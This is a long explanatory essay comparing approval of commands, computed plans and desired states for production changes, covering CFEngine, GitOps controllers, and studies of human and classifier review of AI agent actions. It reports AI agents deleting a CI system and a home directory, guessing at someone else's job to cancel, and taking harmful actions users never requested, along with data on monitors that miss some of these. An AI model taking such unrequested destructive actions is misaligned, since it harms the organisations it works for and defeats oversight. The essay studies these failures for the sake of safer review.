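# Approving a desired state or approving commands: what a human reviewer authorizes when a production system is changed

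## What is being approved when a production system is changed

A production system is the set of servers, databases, networks and software that real users depend on, as opposed to the copies engineers keep for testing. A shop's website and its order database are one example. Engineers constantly change such systems by installing new versions of programs, opening and closing network ports, enlarging disks, and adding machines when traffic grows. A mistake that would waste somebody's afternoon in a test copy can take the shop offline or destroy its orders in production. Many organisations therefore require a second person to review a production change before it is made, and either approve it or send it back.

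Organisations also have a security reason for the rule. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in 2024, describes the checks that software must pass before it runs on Borg, the system that runs programs across the company's machines. Most of Google's source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author. The checks are meant to reduce insider risk by preventing an employee acting alone from accessing user data without authorisation, whether the access is malicious, accidental, or made by someone who has stolen the employee's account.

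The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, has a similar rule for components that an organisation selects. In the copy at myctrl.tools, *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* requires two qualified people to approve and implement the change, with enough expertise to tell whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved. The broader control on configuration changes, *CM-3* in the copy at csf.tools, also separates the steps. People review a proposal and decide on it, then implement the approved change and keep a record.

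The reviewer's approval should establish that the organisation wants the effect of the change and that what later runs is what the reviewer looked at. Google uses extensive tooling for the second. Its build system issues a signed certificate with a cryptographic hash of each finished program, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. By default, the program's settings go through the same review. Borg will not start a job that breaks the policy for its service, except under an emergency override that leaves a log entry and alerts the security team.

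A fingerprint works well for a program, because a program is a file. It works less well for a change, because the same text can have a different effect if the system it acts on is altered between approval and execution. How far the approval still applies then depends on what kind of text the reviewer approved.

### From three servers to five

Suppose a website runs on three web servers and needs five. An engineer can ask for approval of a command, "add two servers", which tells the system to do something now. Or the engineer can ask for approval of a desired state, "there should be five servers", which describes the result without the steps. A program called a controller then repeatedly compares this description with the servers that exist and acts to remove any difference, a cycle called reconciliation. A third option is to ask for approval of a computed plan. A tool reads the description,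 finds that three servers exist, and lists the changes needed ("create two servers") for someone to approve before any are made. Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, can work this way.

If all goes well, all three result in five servers running by lunchtime. The results differ when the system is not in the state the reviewer had in mind.

| Servers running at the time | "Add two" | "There shall be five" | "Create two", computed when there were three |
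|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as the reviewer believed | 5 | 5, after creating two | 5 |
| 4, because a colleague has added one | 6 | 5, after creating one | 6, unless the tool notices and stops |
| 5, because this is a second run | 7 | 5, with nothing to do | 7, unless the tool notices and stops |
| 9, because traffic rose overnight | 11 | 5, after deleting four | 11, unless the tool notices and stops |

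The third row shows the standard argument for desired states. An engineer runs the command, loses the connection, cannot tell whether it worked, and runs it again, which leaves seven servers. Repeating "there shall be five" would be harmless. The last row is just as important, because it shows how approving a desired state can do more damage. A reviewer who approved "five" in the belief that there were three has unknowingly approved the deletion of four servers at a busy moment, whereas the command would only have wasted some money.

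### A light notation

A sequence of commands *c* takes a system from its current state *s* to a new state *c*(*s*), which depends on *s*. A desired state *d* defines a set of acceptable states, *T*(*d*), because a description never fixes every detail. For example, "five servers" does not specify which machines they are, so *T*(*d*) also includes states in which the original three servers have been destroyed and five new ones built. A controller repeatedly applies a step *r*, giving *r*(*s*), *r*(*r*(*s*)) and so on, until the state is in *T*(*d*). A computed plan *p* is a list of changes worked out from *d* and a particular starting state *s*₀, so that *p*(*s*₀) is in *T*(*d*) if every change succeeds. For any other starting state *s*, *p*(*s*) may or may not be in *T*(*d*).

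A reviewer who approves *c* therefore approves the steps, and has to work out the resulting state from a belief about *s*. A reviewer who approves *d* approves the resulting state and leaves the steps to the controller. A reviewer who approves *p* approves steps that start from *s*₀, and can see both the steps and their result as long as the system stays in *s*₀.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, so that *c*(*c*(*s*)) = *c*(*s*) for every state *s*. Adding two servers is not idempotent, because doing it twice adds four. A controller's step converges to the target *T*(*d*) if, from any starting state, repeating the step enough times brings the system into *T*(*d*) and further repetitions keep it there.

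Much of the theory behind these terms comes from Mark Burgess, of Oslo University College. *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine* (Burgess, 2005) describes an operation *O* as idempotent if *O*² = *O*, and as convergent if *Oq* = *q*₀ and *Oq*₀ = *q*₀, meaning that it takes any state *q* to the policy state *q*₀ and changes nothing once there. Convergence is the stronger condition. "If there are fewer than five servers, bring the number up to five" is idempotent, but it leaves nine servers at nine, so it does not converge to exactly five. The equations describe an operation that reaches the policy state in one run. Burgess allows that complicated operations may need several runs, and then a single step need not be idempotent. For example, "add one if there are too few, remove one if there are too many" takes three servers to four on the first run and to five on the second.

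GNU (2001), the free-software project, explained convergence to users in simpler terms, saying that Burgess's tool CFEngine always brings a system closer to the configuration they have defined and never makes it worse. "Worse" here means further from that configuration, so deleting the four busy servers in the table counts as an improvement.

There is a neat piece of algebra underneath the example. Burgess and Couch (2021), in *On system rollback and totalised fields*, treat a setting *X* as a number and distinguish a relative change, which takes *X* to *X* + *q*, from an absolute change, which sets *X* to *q* whatever it was. They write *X* as a column with a 1 beneath it, so that both kinds of change become two-by-two matrices:

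Δ(*q*) = [1 *q*; 0 1]  (relative)

*C*(*q*) = [0 *q*; 0 1]  (absolute)

Here the semicolon separates the rows. Making one change after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Two relative changes add up, so Δ(2)Δ(2) = Δ(4), but setting the count to five twice has the same effect as setting it once, so *C*(5)*C*(5) = *C*(5). Order matters when the two kinds are mixed. If there are three servers, adding two and then setting the count to five gives five, while setting it to five and then adding two gives seven. Δ(2) has an inverse, Δ(−2), but *C*(5) has none because the zero in the corner of *C*(*q*) erases the old value, which is needed to reverse the change.

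This distinction does not quite match the one between commands and desired states. "Set the number of servers to five" is a command, but it is absolute, so running it twice does no harm. Unlike a desired state, it is not reapplied continually, so if a server dies an hour later, nothing brings it back.

Burgess and Couch think repetition matters because real computers are open systems, where changes occur that no operator made. They call the sequence of intended changes the journal and the sequence of states that actually occurred the history, and they conclude that relative changes have unpredictable outcomes in an open system. A reviewer of commands reads a journal entry in advance, and how well it will match the history depends on everything else that changes the machine.

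### How the desired state became something to approve

Burgess writes in *Cfengine some facts* that he introduced CFEngine in Oslo in 1993 to document the desired state of machines "rather than change algorithms". *Computer Immunology* (Burgess, 1998) describes most automation of the time as either generating scripts of commands or cloning machines by copying files from a central store. CFEngine's users instead wrote down what state a machine should be in, and the program made no further changes once the machine reached it. Burgess wanted to reduce the labour of administration. He complained that administrators were called out, like doctors with pagers, for every problem with their machines, and he wanted computers to have something like an immune system.

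*On the theory of system administration* (Burgess, 2000) describes a system's state at any moment as an ideal average state, defined by a sufficiently complete policy, plus a fluctuation. The administrator's short-term task is to keep the fluctuation small. The paper assumes that policy changes over weeks or months, while users and faults disturb the system within hours. It also notes that human response time has no upper limit, since people sleep and are busy, whereas a scheduled program can respond within a few cycles. Although the paper is not about approval, it seems to follow that human judgement belongs with the policy, because if someone had to approve every correction, automatic repairs would have to wait for that person.

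Burgess also argued against caring which path a system takes to its ideal state. Each setting can be pictured as an axis, and each deviation as a number of steps away from the ideal. If two settings are off by three steps and two steps, the five steps back can be taken in 5!/(3!·2!) = 10 orders. With four settings off by three steps each, there are 369,600. If all of these routes are equally good, it makes little sense to insist on one of them. CFEngine moves the system towards the ideal from its current state, without reconstructing how it deviated.

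Traugott and Brown (2002) objected to that "if" in *Why Order Matters*. They argued that machines which maintain themselves are running self-modifying code, with feedback loops that simple state-machine rules do not capture. An early change can alter how a later one behaves, and then the routes are not equivalent. A declarative language does not remove this difficulty. Puppet is a later configuration tool whose scripts describe resources and leave their order partly open. The checking tool presented in *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts* (2016) detected all the idempotence and convergence faults in a set of Puppet scripts with known problems, then found previously unknown faults in a large random sample. Whoever writes a configuration has to make it converge, and a reviewer who sees "there shall be" at the top of a file should not assume that it does.

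Kubernetes, the open-source system that Google developed for running containers (applications packaged together with the files they need), is built around controllers. Each object in it has a specification, which holds the desired state, and a status, which holds the current one. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat and says that a cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages, may never reach a stable state. Controllers routinely do something close to the server example. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* describes a controller that counts the running copies of an application, compares the count with the desired number, and creates or removes copies. If the controller crashes, it resumes where it left off, because it acts on the state it observes rather than a stored list of steps. A separate program, the auto-scaler, can change the desired number as demand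 changes, so the "five" that a person approved may be replaced, even within the desired state.

There was still no natural place for a human reviewer. Governor (2017), in *Oh Hai GitOps. What is GitOps?*, reported that the software company Weaveworks had begun to use the word "GitOps" for operations by pull request. A pull request is a proposed edit to a version-controlled repository, which colleagues see as a line-by-line difference and merge once they approve it. Weaveworks kept the description of its whole system in one repository, made operational changes through pull requests, and used tools to detect and correct any differences between the repository and the running system. Atlassian had arrived at much the same practice under another name. Garfield and Rigby (2021), in *OpenGitOps 1.0 is finally here and why you should care*, credit the term to Alexis Richardson and give the four principles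 that an industry group later settled on: the desired state is declarative, versioned and immutable, pulled automatically by software, and continuously reconciled. The principles do not include human review, which happens in the pull request, where the reviewer approves an edit to *d*.

AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out with tools, have reopened the choice because they can work either way. An agent can run commands on a production system, or it can edit the description of its desired state and open a pull request. HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes a company that gave an agent command-line access to its production cluster. The agent deleted the system that builds and tests the company's code, and the company's agents now open pull requests instead.

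An agent also differs from a controller, even though "give it a goal and let it act" could describe either. *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question* (Fussell, 2026) notes that a developer has written a controller's logic in advance and the controller cannot choose a novel next action. An agent can, so a reviewer who knows only its goal knows much less about the path than one who approves a desired state for a familiar controller. Agents often also offer a work plan, a prose outline of what they intend to do. No tool has derived this outline from the state of the system, even though it can look a lot like a computed plan, and the commands that follow need not match it.

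## Approving a sequence of commands

Suppose the shop's engineers have finished with an experiment, and one of them asks a colleague to approve a single line that will clear it away:

`kubectl delete deployments --all`

Engineers use the program kubectl to send instructions to a Kubernetes cluster, and a deployment is the object that keeps a chosen number of copies of an application running. The command does not name a cluster or a particular deployment, so the reviewer has to guess both.

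### From the text to its effect

The engineer types the line into a shell, a program that reads commands and starts other programs. The shell first expands abbreviations. It replaces an asterisk with the names of matching files, a dollar sign and variable name with the variable's current value, and a tilde with the location of the user's home directory. This line has nothing to expand, so kubectl receives what the reviewer read. When a line does contain an abbreviation, the program can receive something the reviewer did not read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. In one of them, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde but did not mark the tilde as an ordinary character. The shell replaced it with the location of the home directory, and the agent deleted the home directory instead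 of the file.

Kubectl next reads a settings file on the engineer's machine, which holds the selected cluster, the credentials for it, and usually a default namespace (a named compartment inside the cluster). None of this appears in the command. If somebody switched the selection to production an hour ago to look at a log, the same 32-character command now runs against production.

| | Test cluster selected | Production cluster selected |
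|---|---|---|
| Text the reviewer approved | `kubectl delete deployments --all` | `kubectl delete deployments --all` |
| Deployments in the selected namespace | `trial-a`, `trial-b` | `web`, `search`, `checkout` |
| Requests kubectl sends | Two deletions | Three deletions |
| Result | The experiment disappears | Customers cannot order |

Kubectl carries out the command by requesting a list of deployments from the cluster's API server, which handles every request to change the cluster, and then sending a deletion request for each one. The server checks whether the credentials permit each request, so with narrower credentials the mistaken command would have failed with an error. Once the server has removed a deployment, controllers shut down its running copies. Kubectl can print "deleted" while some of those copies are still running, so even the output is only indirect evidence of the command's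 effect.

The engineer can easily improve much of this by naming the cluster, the namespace and the two deployments in the command, and the reviewer can refuse any command that leaves them out.

Commands that start other code are harder to deal with. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which tells a build tool to remove the results of the last build and then build again. The tool looks up the meaning of "clean" in a file inside the project. In one of the paper's two workspaces, "clean" deletes only the build directory, but in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which of these it will do.

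Their remedy, a tool called Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and records what it did to files and which network connections it tried to open. An AI model then uses this record to decide whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool that the agent had to run contained hidden destructive code. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of 102 harmless versions of these tasks, which had the same request and the same command. But Caper can restore only what is inside the container, and it switches off the network to prevent effects elsewhere. A command that changes a production cluster has to reach that cluster to work, so rehearsing it would require a realistic copy of the cluster.

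A command that names an exact target can still mislead a reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, to cancel "my job". The agent listed the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. A reviewer would have seen a precise job name in the command, but no sign that the agent had guessed it or that the job might be someone else's.

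### When step four of seven fails

Most production changes take more than one command. Suppose the shop wants to move its 100,000 orders to a new database table, and the reviewer approves these steps:

1. Show customers a maintenance page.
2. Stop the order program.
3. Copy the old orders table to a backup file, overwriting the file's previous contents.
4. Empty the new table, then move the orders into it in batches, deleting each batch from the old table.
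5. Install a version of the order program that uses the new table.
6. Start the order program.
7. Take down the maintenance page.

The disk fills up during step 4, after 60,000 orders have moved to the new table. The old table still holds 40,000, the backup file holds all 100,000, and the shop is closed. The reviewer did not approve this state or any way to recover from it.

Running the whole list again would permanently lose 60,000 orders. Steps 1 and 2 would do no harm, because the page is already up and the program has already stopped. Step 3 would then replace the complete backup with a copy of the 40,000 orders left in the old table, and step 4 would empty the new table, which holds the other 60,000. Resuming at step 4 would also empty the new table, but the full backup would survive. Skipping to step 5 would reopen the shop with 40,000 orders missing. The best fix is probably to free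 some disk space, restore the old table from the backup and start again, but that means running commands that nobody has reviewed.

The failure left the system in a state *s*′ that is neither the starting state *s* nor the approved result *c*(*s*), so a rerun produces *c*(*s*′). If every step were idempotent, it would be safe to repeat a step that had just succeeded. Repeating the whole list would still be unsafe, because step 3, though harmless when run twice in a row, does serious damage when run after step 4 has half finished.

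A database can avoid some of this with a transaction, a group of changes that it makes either completely or not at all. If step 4 had been one transaction, all the orders would have stayed in the old table when the disk filled up. But a database transaction does not cover the maintenance page, the backup file or the installed program. For a sequence that spans several systems, someone has to write down what to do after each possible failure, and the reviewer has to read those instructions too.

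The list may also keep running after a command fails, as a shell script does by default. Traugott and Brown describe a colleague who wanted to clean out a directory on a machine. The development group's source code, stored elsewhere on the network, normally appeared in that same directory, so he meant to disconnect it, delete the files underneath, and reconnect it. The disconnection failed because someone was using the directory. His pager went off while he was dealing with that, and when he came back he went ahead with the deletion, which removed the source code. Nobody had backed it up for quite some time. Traugott and Brown conclude that administration tools should halt on error by default. In the shop's case, halting leaves customers looking at a maintenance page but preserves every order.

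### Replaying what worked in the test

The best argument for approving commands is that someone may already have run them, in the same order, on a machine just like the one in production.

Traugott and Brown base their argument on dividing management methods into divergent, convergent and congruent. Under divergent management, machines drift away from a common baseline, typically because people make changes by hand or in different orders. Convergent management uses a tool such as CFEngine to bring machines closer to a baseline, but the baseline describes only some of their files. Under congruent management, every machine matches a complete description of its disk, apart from user data and logs. As a quick test for congruence, they suggest asking how the organisation would rebuild its oldest and most complex machine. If it could replay years of administrators' work in an hour, unattended,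 and restore only the user data from backup, its management is probably congruent.

In their view, the practical way to describe a disk completely is to give the procedure that produces it, meaning the initial installation followed by every later change in order. The order matters because one change can affect the next, for instance by altering the administration tool. Reading the code will not reliably reveal such interactions, so administrators have to test. A test validates a change only under the conditions of the test, which include all the earlier changes, so production machines should receive the same changes in the same order as the test machine.

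Traugott and Brown give the example of an administrator who installs package "foo", tests it and puts it into production, then does the same with package "bar" some weeks later. Both work. The two packages might share a library, and finding out whether it would be safe to install them in the reverse order would take expert analysis. Traugott and Brown cite work by D'Amelia and Hart on Red Hat packages, which found that installation order can matter even when the packages declare no dependency on each other. Installing foo and then bar on every future machine takes less work than analyzing the order. Traugott and Brown's tool, ISconf, repeats the original order by keeping a list of changes that administrators add to only at the end, and it stops at the first failure.

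Congruence addresses the main weakness of commands well, because the reviewer no longer has to guess the starting state. If the test and production machines started from the same image and have had the same changes since, a sequence that worked on the test machine should work on the production machine, and the reviewer can look at the test result instead of working out from the text what the commands will do.

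Traugott and Brown's evidence on cost is weaker. They say replaying changes in a fixed order appears to be the least-cost method of managing multiple machines. Their supporting graph plots a calculation for 300 machines, using inputs they describe as typical, and they say the results agree with infrastructures they have converted. They also wrote the tool they recommend. However, they acknowledge that much of their theoretical argument is "still subject to proof" and that convergent tools are better at repairing machines automatically.

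The argument also works better for installed software than for live data. The shop's seven steps could succeed on a test copy with 1,000 orders and still fill the disk in production. A test machine cannot reproduce the traffic on a cluster where an auto-scaler keeps changing the number of servers. A successful test is evidence about the production system only to the extent that the two systems match in whatever the commands depend on.

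Commands have two further advantages that do not depend on congruence. First, a direct command names its deletions. "Delete the old table" is hard to overlook, whereas an edit to a desired state may cause a deletion just by leaving lines out. Second, the word "delete" seems to make people check more carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But this protection is incomplete. `make clean` can delete source code without containing the word "delete", and Zhong and colleagues list several other ways to remove a file without `rm`.

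A reviewer can also check the order of the commands, and object if the backup does not come before the move. Some operations, such as restarting a program, are done for the action itself and may leave no lasting state to describe.

### An agent chooses the next command after seeing the last result

When an AI agent works interactively, there is usually no list of commands to approve in advance, as there was in the cases discussed so far. In the loop that Zhong and colleagues describe, the language model proposes an action, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. A session can go through hundreds of these cycles.

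Suppose the agent has to find out why the shop's checkout is slow. It might begin by reading a log. If the log shows a full disk, it will look for large files, and if it shows database errors, it will examine the database. Command *t* is a function of the task and all the outputs so far:

*c*ₜ = *f*(task, *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ₋₁)

Nobody can write *c*₂ before the session starts, because it depends on *o*₁. The agent could submit a script with a branch for every output it expects, but the script would grow quickly and would still fail at the first output the agent did not expect. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make the same point about permissions. A user cannot specify in advance everything the agent may need to do, because new sub-goals emerge during the work and the system changes. Of the 21 agent products they examined, 15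 ask the user to approve individual operations as they come up.

Approving commands one at a time differs from reviewing a prepared list because the reviewer sees command 4 without commands 5 to 7, and has to remember commands 1 to 3. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. Copying the customer table to a temporary file could be the start of a sensible repair. If the agent then uploads its temporary files to an outside service for analysis, the two steps together leak customer data, though each might be approved on its own.

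An organisation can regain some of the benefits of a prepared list by separating diagnosis from change. The agent investigates with read-only credentials, then lists the commands it proposes. A person reviews these together and can test them as a sequence. Practitioners would probably accept this, since 98.1% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' permission questions said they were more willing to grant read-only access. The list can still go out of date between diagnosis and approval, and reading sensitive data carries its own risks.

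### How well people review an agent's commands

The largest body of data on approving commands one at a time comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. The documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which most file edits, shell commands and network requests wait for the user's approval. In auto mode, another AI model, called the classifier, reviews these actions instead.

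Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the work plans Claude presents for approval. These figures do not come from a controlled comparison, so they do not establish that people review plans far better than commands. Most commands in a coding session are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, and a user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design. The figures suggest that people engage more with plans, but do not show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

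Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence of poor review. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Of the 116 it allowed, testers had refused 6 and approved 110.

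The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell during long sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many similar requests, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

If fatigue is the cause, asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model, not a study of human reviewers. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose a reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous commands they see when prompts are rare, but only 5% when they must review every command. If the reviewer sees only a selection that includes a fraction *f* of the dangerous commands, they stop 0.17*f* of all dangerous commands. This is better than reviewing everything if *f* is above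 0.05/0.17, or about 29%, so even a mediocre filter would help, though either approach would still miss far too many dangerous commands for a production database.

Many users have in effect stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole language interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is in practice the same as allowing any shell command, because a Python program can also delete files or call a cloud provider. These rules are easy to create. Zhong and colleagues show an approval prompt that OpenAI's agent Codex produced after a request to change one word in one file. The prompt contains a small script with an existence check, an error message, an edit and a search.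 The user approves the script and tells Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can change.

The 13.6% should be treated with caution because the testers were not working on their own systems, had nothing to lose if a command went wrong, and each saw only one planted command. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) found the general point about fatigue convincing but noted that the classifier still misses 11%. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

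Among real-use sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. One weakness of this comparison is that users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Another is that an AI model did the grading.

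An independent experiment found much better human review under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions by an assistant, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excess ones, averaging about eight seconds per action. The prompts were in plain language and stated the data, recipient or amount involved, for example "permanently delete an old work timesheet". Excess actions were also common, at 7 in 18, and the session was short.

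These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is due to wording. Still, the result suggests that people can review actions fairly well when prompts are few and describe each action's effect. Standing rules did not help. Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved most of the excess actions they were asked about, so the group blocked only about 40% of excess actions overall.

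Surveys of developers also suggest that attention is uneven, though they rely on self-reports. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully review text in a repository do not seem to automatically review prompts in the middle of a task with the same care.

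Replacing the person with a classifier does not solve the problem of missing context. When Anthropic first described its classifier, it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' outputs, so it could not check, for instance, whether a job belonged to the user. The company has since given it more information, such as the state of the repository before a command that would discard work. Auto mode was also one of the six systems that did much worse than Caper on hidden destructive code, although that test used an OpenAI model as the classifier.

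Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite the 13.6% figure. It has a careful reviewer in mind, and it conceded in its earlier article that such a person would arguably be worse off handing the decision to the classifier. None of these studies measured how well a second engineer reviews a short, prepared list of commands that names its targets and comes with the results of a test run. The figures for developers clicking through prompts during their own work are a poor guide to how well that engineer would do.

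## Approving a target configuration that a control loop enforces

Suppose the shop keeps a description of its Kubernetes cluster in a repository managed with Git, a version-control program. To release version 2.5 of the website, an engineer opens a pull request that changes `image: shop/web:2.4` to `image: shop/web:2.5`. (An image is the packaged program from which Kubernetes starts containers.) A colleague compares the two lines, approves the edit and merges it. A few minutes later customers are using version 2.5, although nobody has sent a command to the cluster.

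This arrangement follows the GitOps principles described earlier, under which software fetches the description of the desired state from the repository and keeps the system in line with it. OpenGitOps requires the software only to "attempt to apply" that state. Attempts can fail, and much research on controllers is about how they fail.

### From the merge to the running system

Argo CD and Flux are open-source controllers that apply these principles to Kubernetes. Because they fetch the description themselves, the engineer needs no credentials for the production cluster. The controller's settings specify which cluster to change, so it is much harder to repeat the mistake of deleting things in the wrong cluster because it was the one selected on a laptop.

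Flux's *Kustomization*, a page of the project's documentation, shows the sequence with a small example. After the merge, Flux does the following:

1. It fetches the new version of the repository's `master` branch, which it checks every five minutes.
2. It builds the complete Kubernetes objects from the files in one directory.
3. It checks these objects against the cluster's API server without changing anything.
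4. It applies them, and the cluster's own controllers begin to replace the running copies of the website.
5. If someone has configured health checks, it waits to see whether the new copies start properly, and marks the result as ready or not ready.

Flux compares the cluster with the description again every ten minutes and corrects any difference. It can also wait for one group of objects to be ready before it applies another, which adds some ordering that the description otherwise lacks.

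A failed health check does not withdraw the approval. Version 2.5 is still in the repository and remains the target until someone merges another edit. The controller also does not need a record of the approval. In the example, it follows a branch, so any commit that reaches the branch takes effect, and the repository's rules have to keep unreviewed commits out.

The settings determine when the approval takes effect. In Argo CD, a "sync" applies the description to the cluster, and Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes several ways to trigger one. Automated sync has to be switched on, and so does self-healing, which starts a sync when the cluster itself has changed.

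| Settings | When a merged edit takes effect | If someone changes a described setting by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Argo CD, manual sync | When someone starts a sync | The change stays until the next sync |
| Argo CD, automated sync | Normally within 3 minutes | The change stays until the next sync, usually after another merge |
| Argo CD, automated sync and self-healing | Normally within 3 minutes | Argo CD reverts it, by default after 5 seconds |
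| Flux, as in the example | Normally within 5 minutes | Flux reverts it within 10 minutes |

With manual sync, approving the pull request authorizes the change, and whoever starts the sync decides when to apply it and can check the state of the cluster first. But if three pull requests have merged since the last sync, the next sync applies all three together, and possibly nobody has reviewed the combination. With automated sync, the merge is the last human decision. The edit doesn't show which sync mode is in use, so a reviewer who approves it on Friday evening may wrongly assume that the release will wait until Monday.

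### Reviewing a template is not reviewing what is applied

Repositories for larger systems often do not contain the finished configuration. The shop's test and production clusters need nearly the same objects, so engineers write them once and use a program to generate each cluster's version. Helm fills in a template with values from a file. Kustomize applies each cluster's edits to a common set of files, called a base. The reviewer reads these inputs, and the controller applies the configuration generated from them.

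A reviewer can't reliably judge the size of a change from the size of the edit, because a 300-line cleanup can affect no objects and a one-line edit to a shared template can affect sixty.

Some of the inputs may not even be in the repository. Suppose the reviewer approves these two lines:

```
replicas: ${web_replicas}
image: shop/web:stable
```

Flux can take the value of `web_replicas` from a settings object inside the cluster. Anyone with permission to edit that object can then change the number of copies without a pull request. If the cluster supplies other variables but not this one, perhaps because of a spelling mistake, Flux substitutes an empty string. The template can include a default, as in `${web_replicas:=3}`, but under its standard settings Flux skips substitution entirely when it finds no variables, so the default isn't applied.

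The tag `stable` is floating, which means the image's publisher can move it to a different image at any time. The machines in the cluster look up the tag when they fetch the image, so a copy that starts on Tuesday may run a different program from one that started on Monday, even if nothing in the repository has changed. Naming the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, avoids this problem.

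Kustomize can also use a remote base, which is a set of files from another repository. If the reference points to a branch, the owners of the other repository can change the shop's production system by merging an edit. A reference to a specific commit prevents this.

A more thorough remedy is to render the files before the review. An automated job runs Helm or Kustomize and commits the finished objects, and the controller reads only those. The reviewer then sees a line-by-line diff of the objects, which includes any unexpected change to the sixtieth one. The reviewer may still miss it, because rendered diffs are long and repetitive, and people skim them for the same reasons that they skim commands.

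Rendering early also leaves some gaps. The rendered file can still contain floating tags, and it lacks any values that Flux fills in inside the cluster. An engineer can imitate Flux's substitution on a laptop with its command-line tool, but the preview uses whatever values are set on the laptop. If the repository stores passwords in an encrypted file for Flux to decrypt, the reviewer can see that a password has changed but not whether the new one is correct.

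### The approval stays in force

If the controller corrects drift, approval of a desired state lasts as long as the description stays in the repository, whereas approval of a command ends once the command has run.

Suppose the checkout program keeps crashing because it runs out of memory. The engineer on call raises its memory limit from 512 to 1,024 megabytes directly in the cluster, and the crashes stop, but the repository still has 512. With self-healing on, Argo CD restores the old limit about five seconds later. Flux, with the settings in its example, restores it within ten minutes. The longer delay may be worse for the engineer, who has stopped watching by then.

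The engineer should change the limit in the repository, which at that hour means finding a reviewer or using an emergency procedure. The engineer can also suspend Flux for that group of objects, but this stops new releases too, so if the engineer forgets to lift the suspension, later approvals have no effect. In Argo CD, turning off self-healing may not protect the repair, because an application can draw its description from several sources, and a change in any of them can trigger a sync that overwrites the repair.

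In the notation used earlier, approving *d* authorises the correction *r*(*s*) for every state *s* the system enters until someone replaces *d*, though the reviewer probably considered only one of those states. A control loop that compares the system with *d* every ten minutes makes 144 comparisons a day, or 52,560 a year.

Automatic enforcement helps when an intruder or a careless colleague opens a network port that the approved description keeps closed, because the controller closes it again without anyone having to intervene. But the controller cannot distinguish sabotage from an emergency repair, because both are differences from the description. It also corrects only what the description covers, so a setting added by hand that the description does not mention will usually remain.

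A standing approval can also stay in force after the reason for it has passed. If a reviewer approves twenty servers for a sale in March, the shop will still be paying for twenty in November unless somebody edits the file. Deleting the description ends the enforcement, but it also deletes the resource if pruning is on. When engineers upgrade the controller, they change *r* for every description already approved, so an upgrade probably deserves a more careful review than most of the edits that pass through the controller.

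### Two programs that set the same number

A controller can undo changes made by other programs as well as by people. Suppose the repository has `replicas: 3` for the website, and an autoscaler tries to keep the average processor use of each copy at 60% of its allotted share. Evening traffic pushes the three copies to 160%. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler multiplies the number of copies by the ratio of measured to intended use and rounds up, which here gives 3 × 160/60 = 8, enough to bring use back to 60%. The self-healing controller then resets the number to 3 to match the repository.

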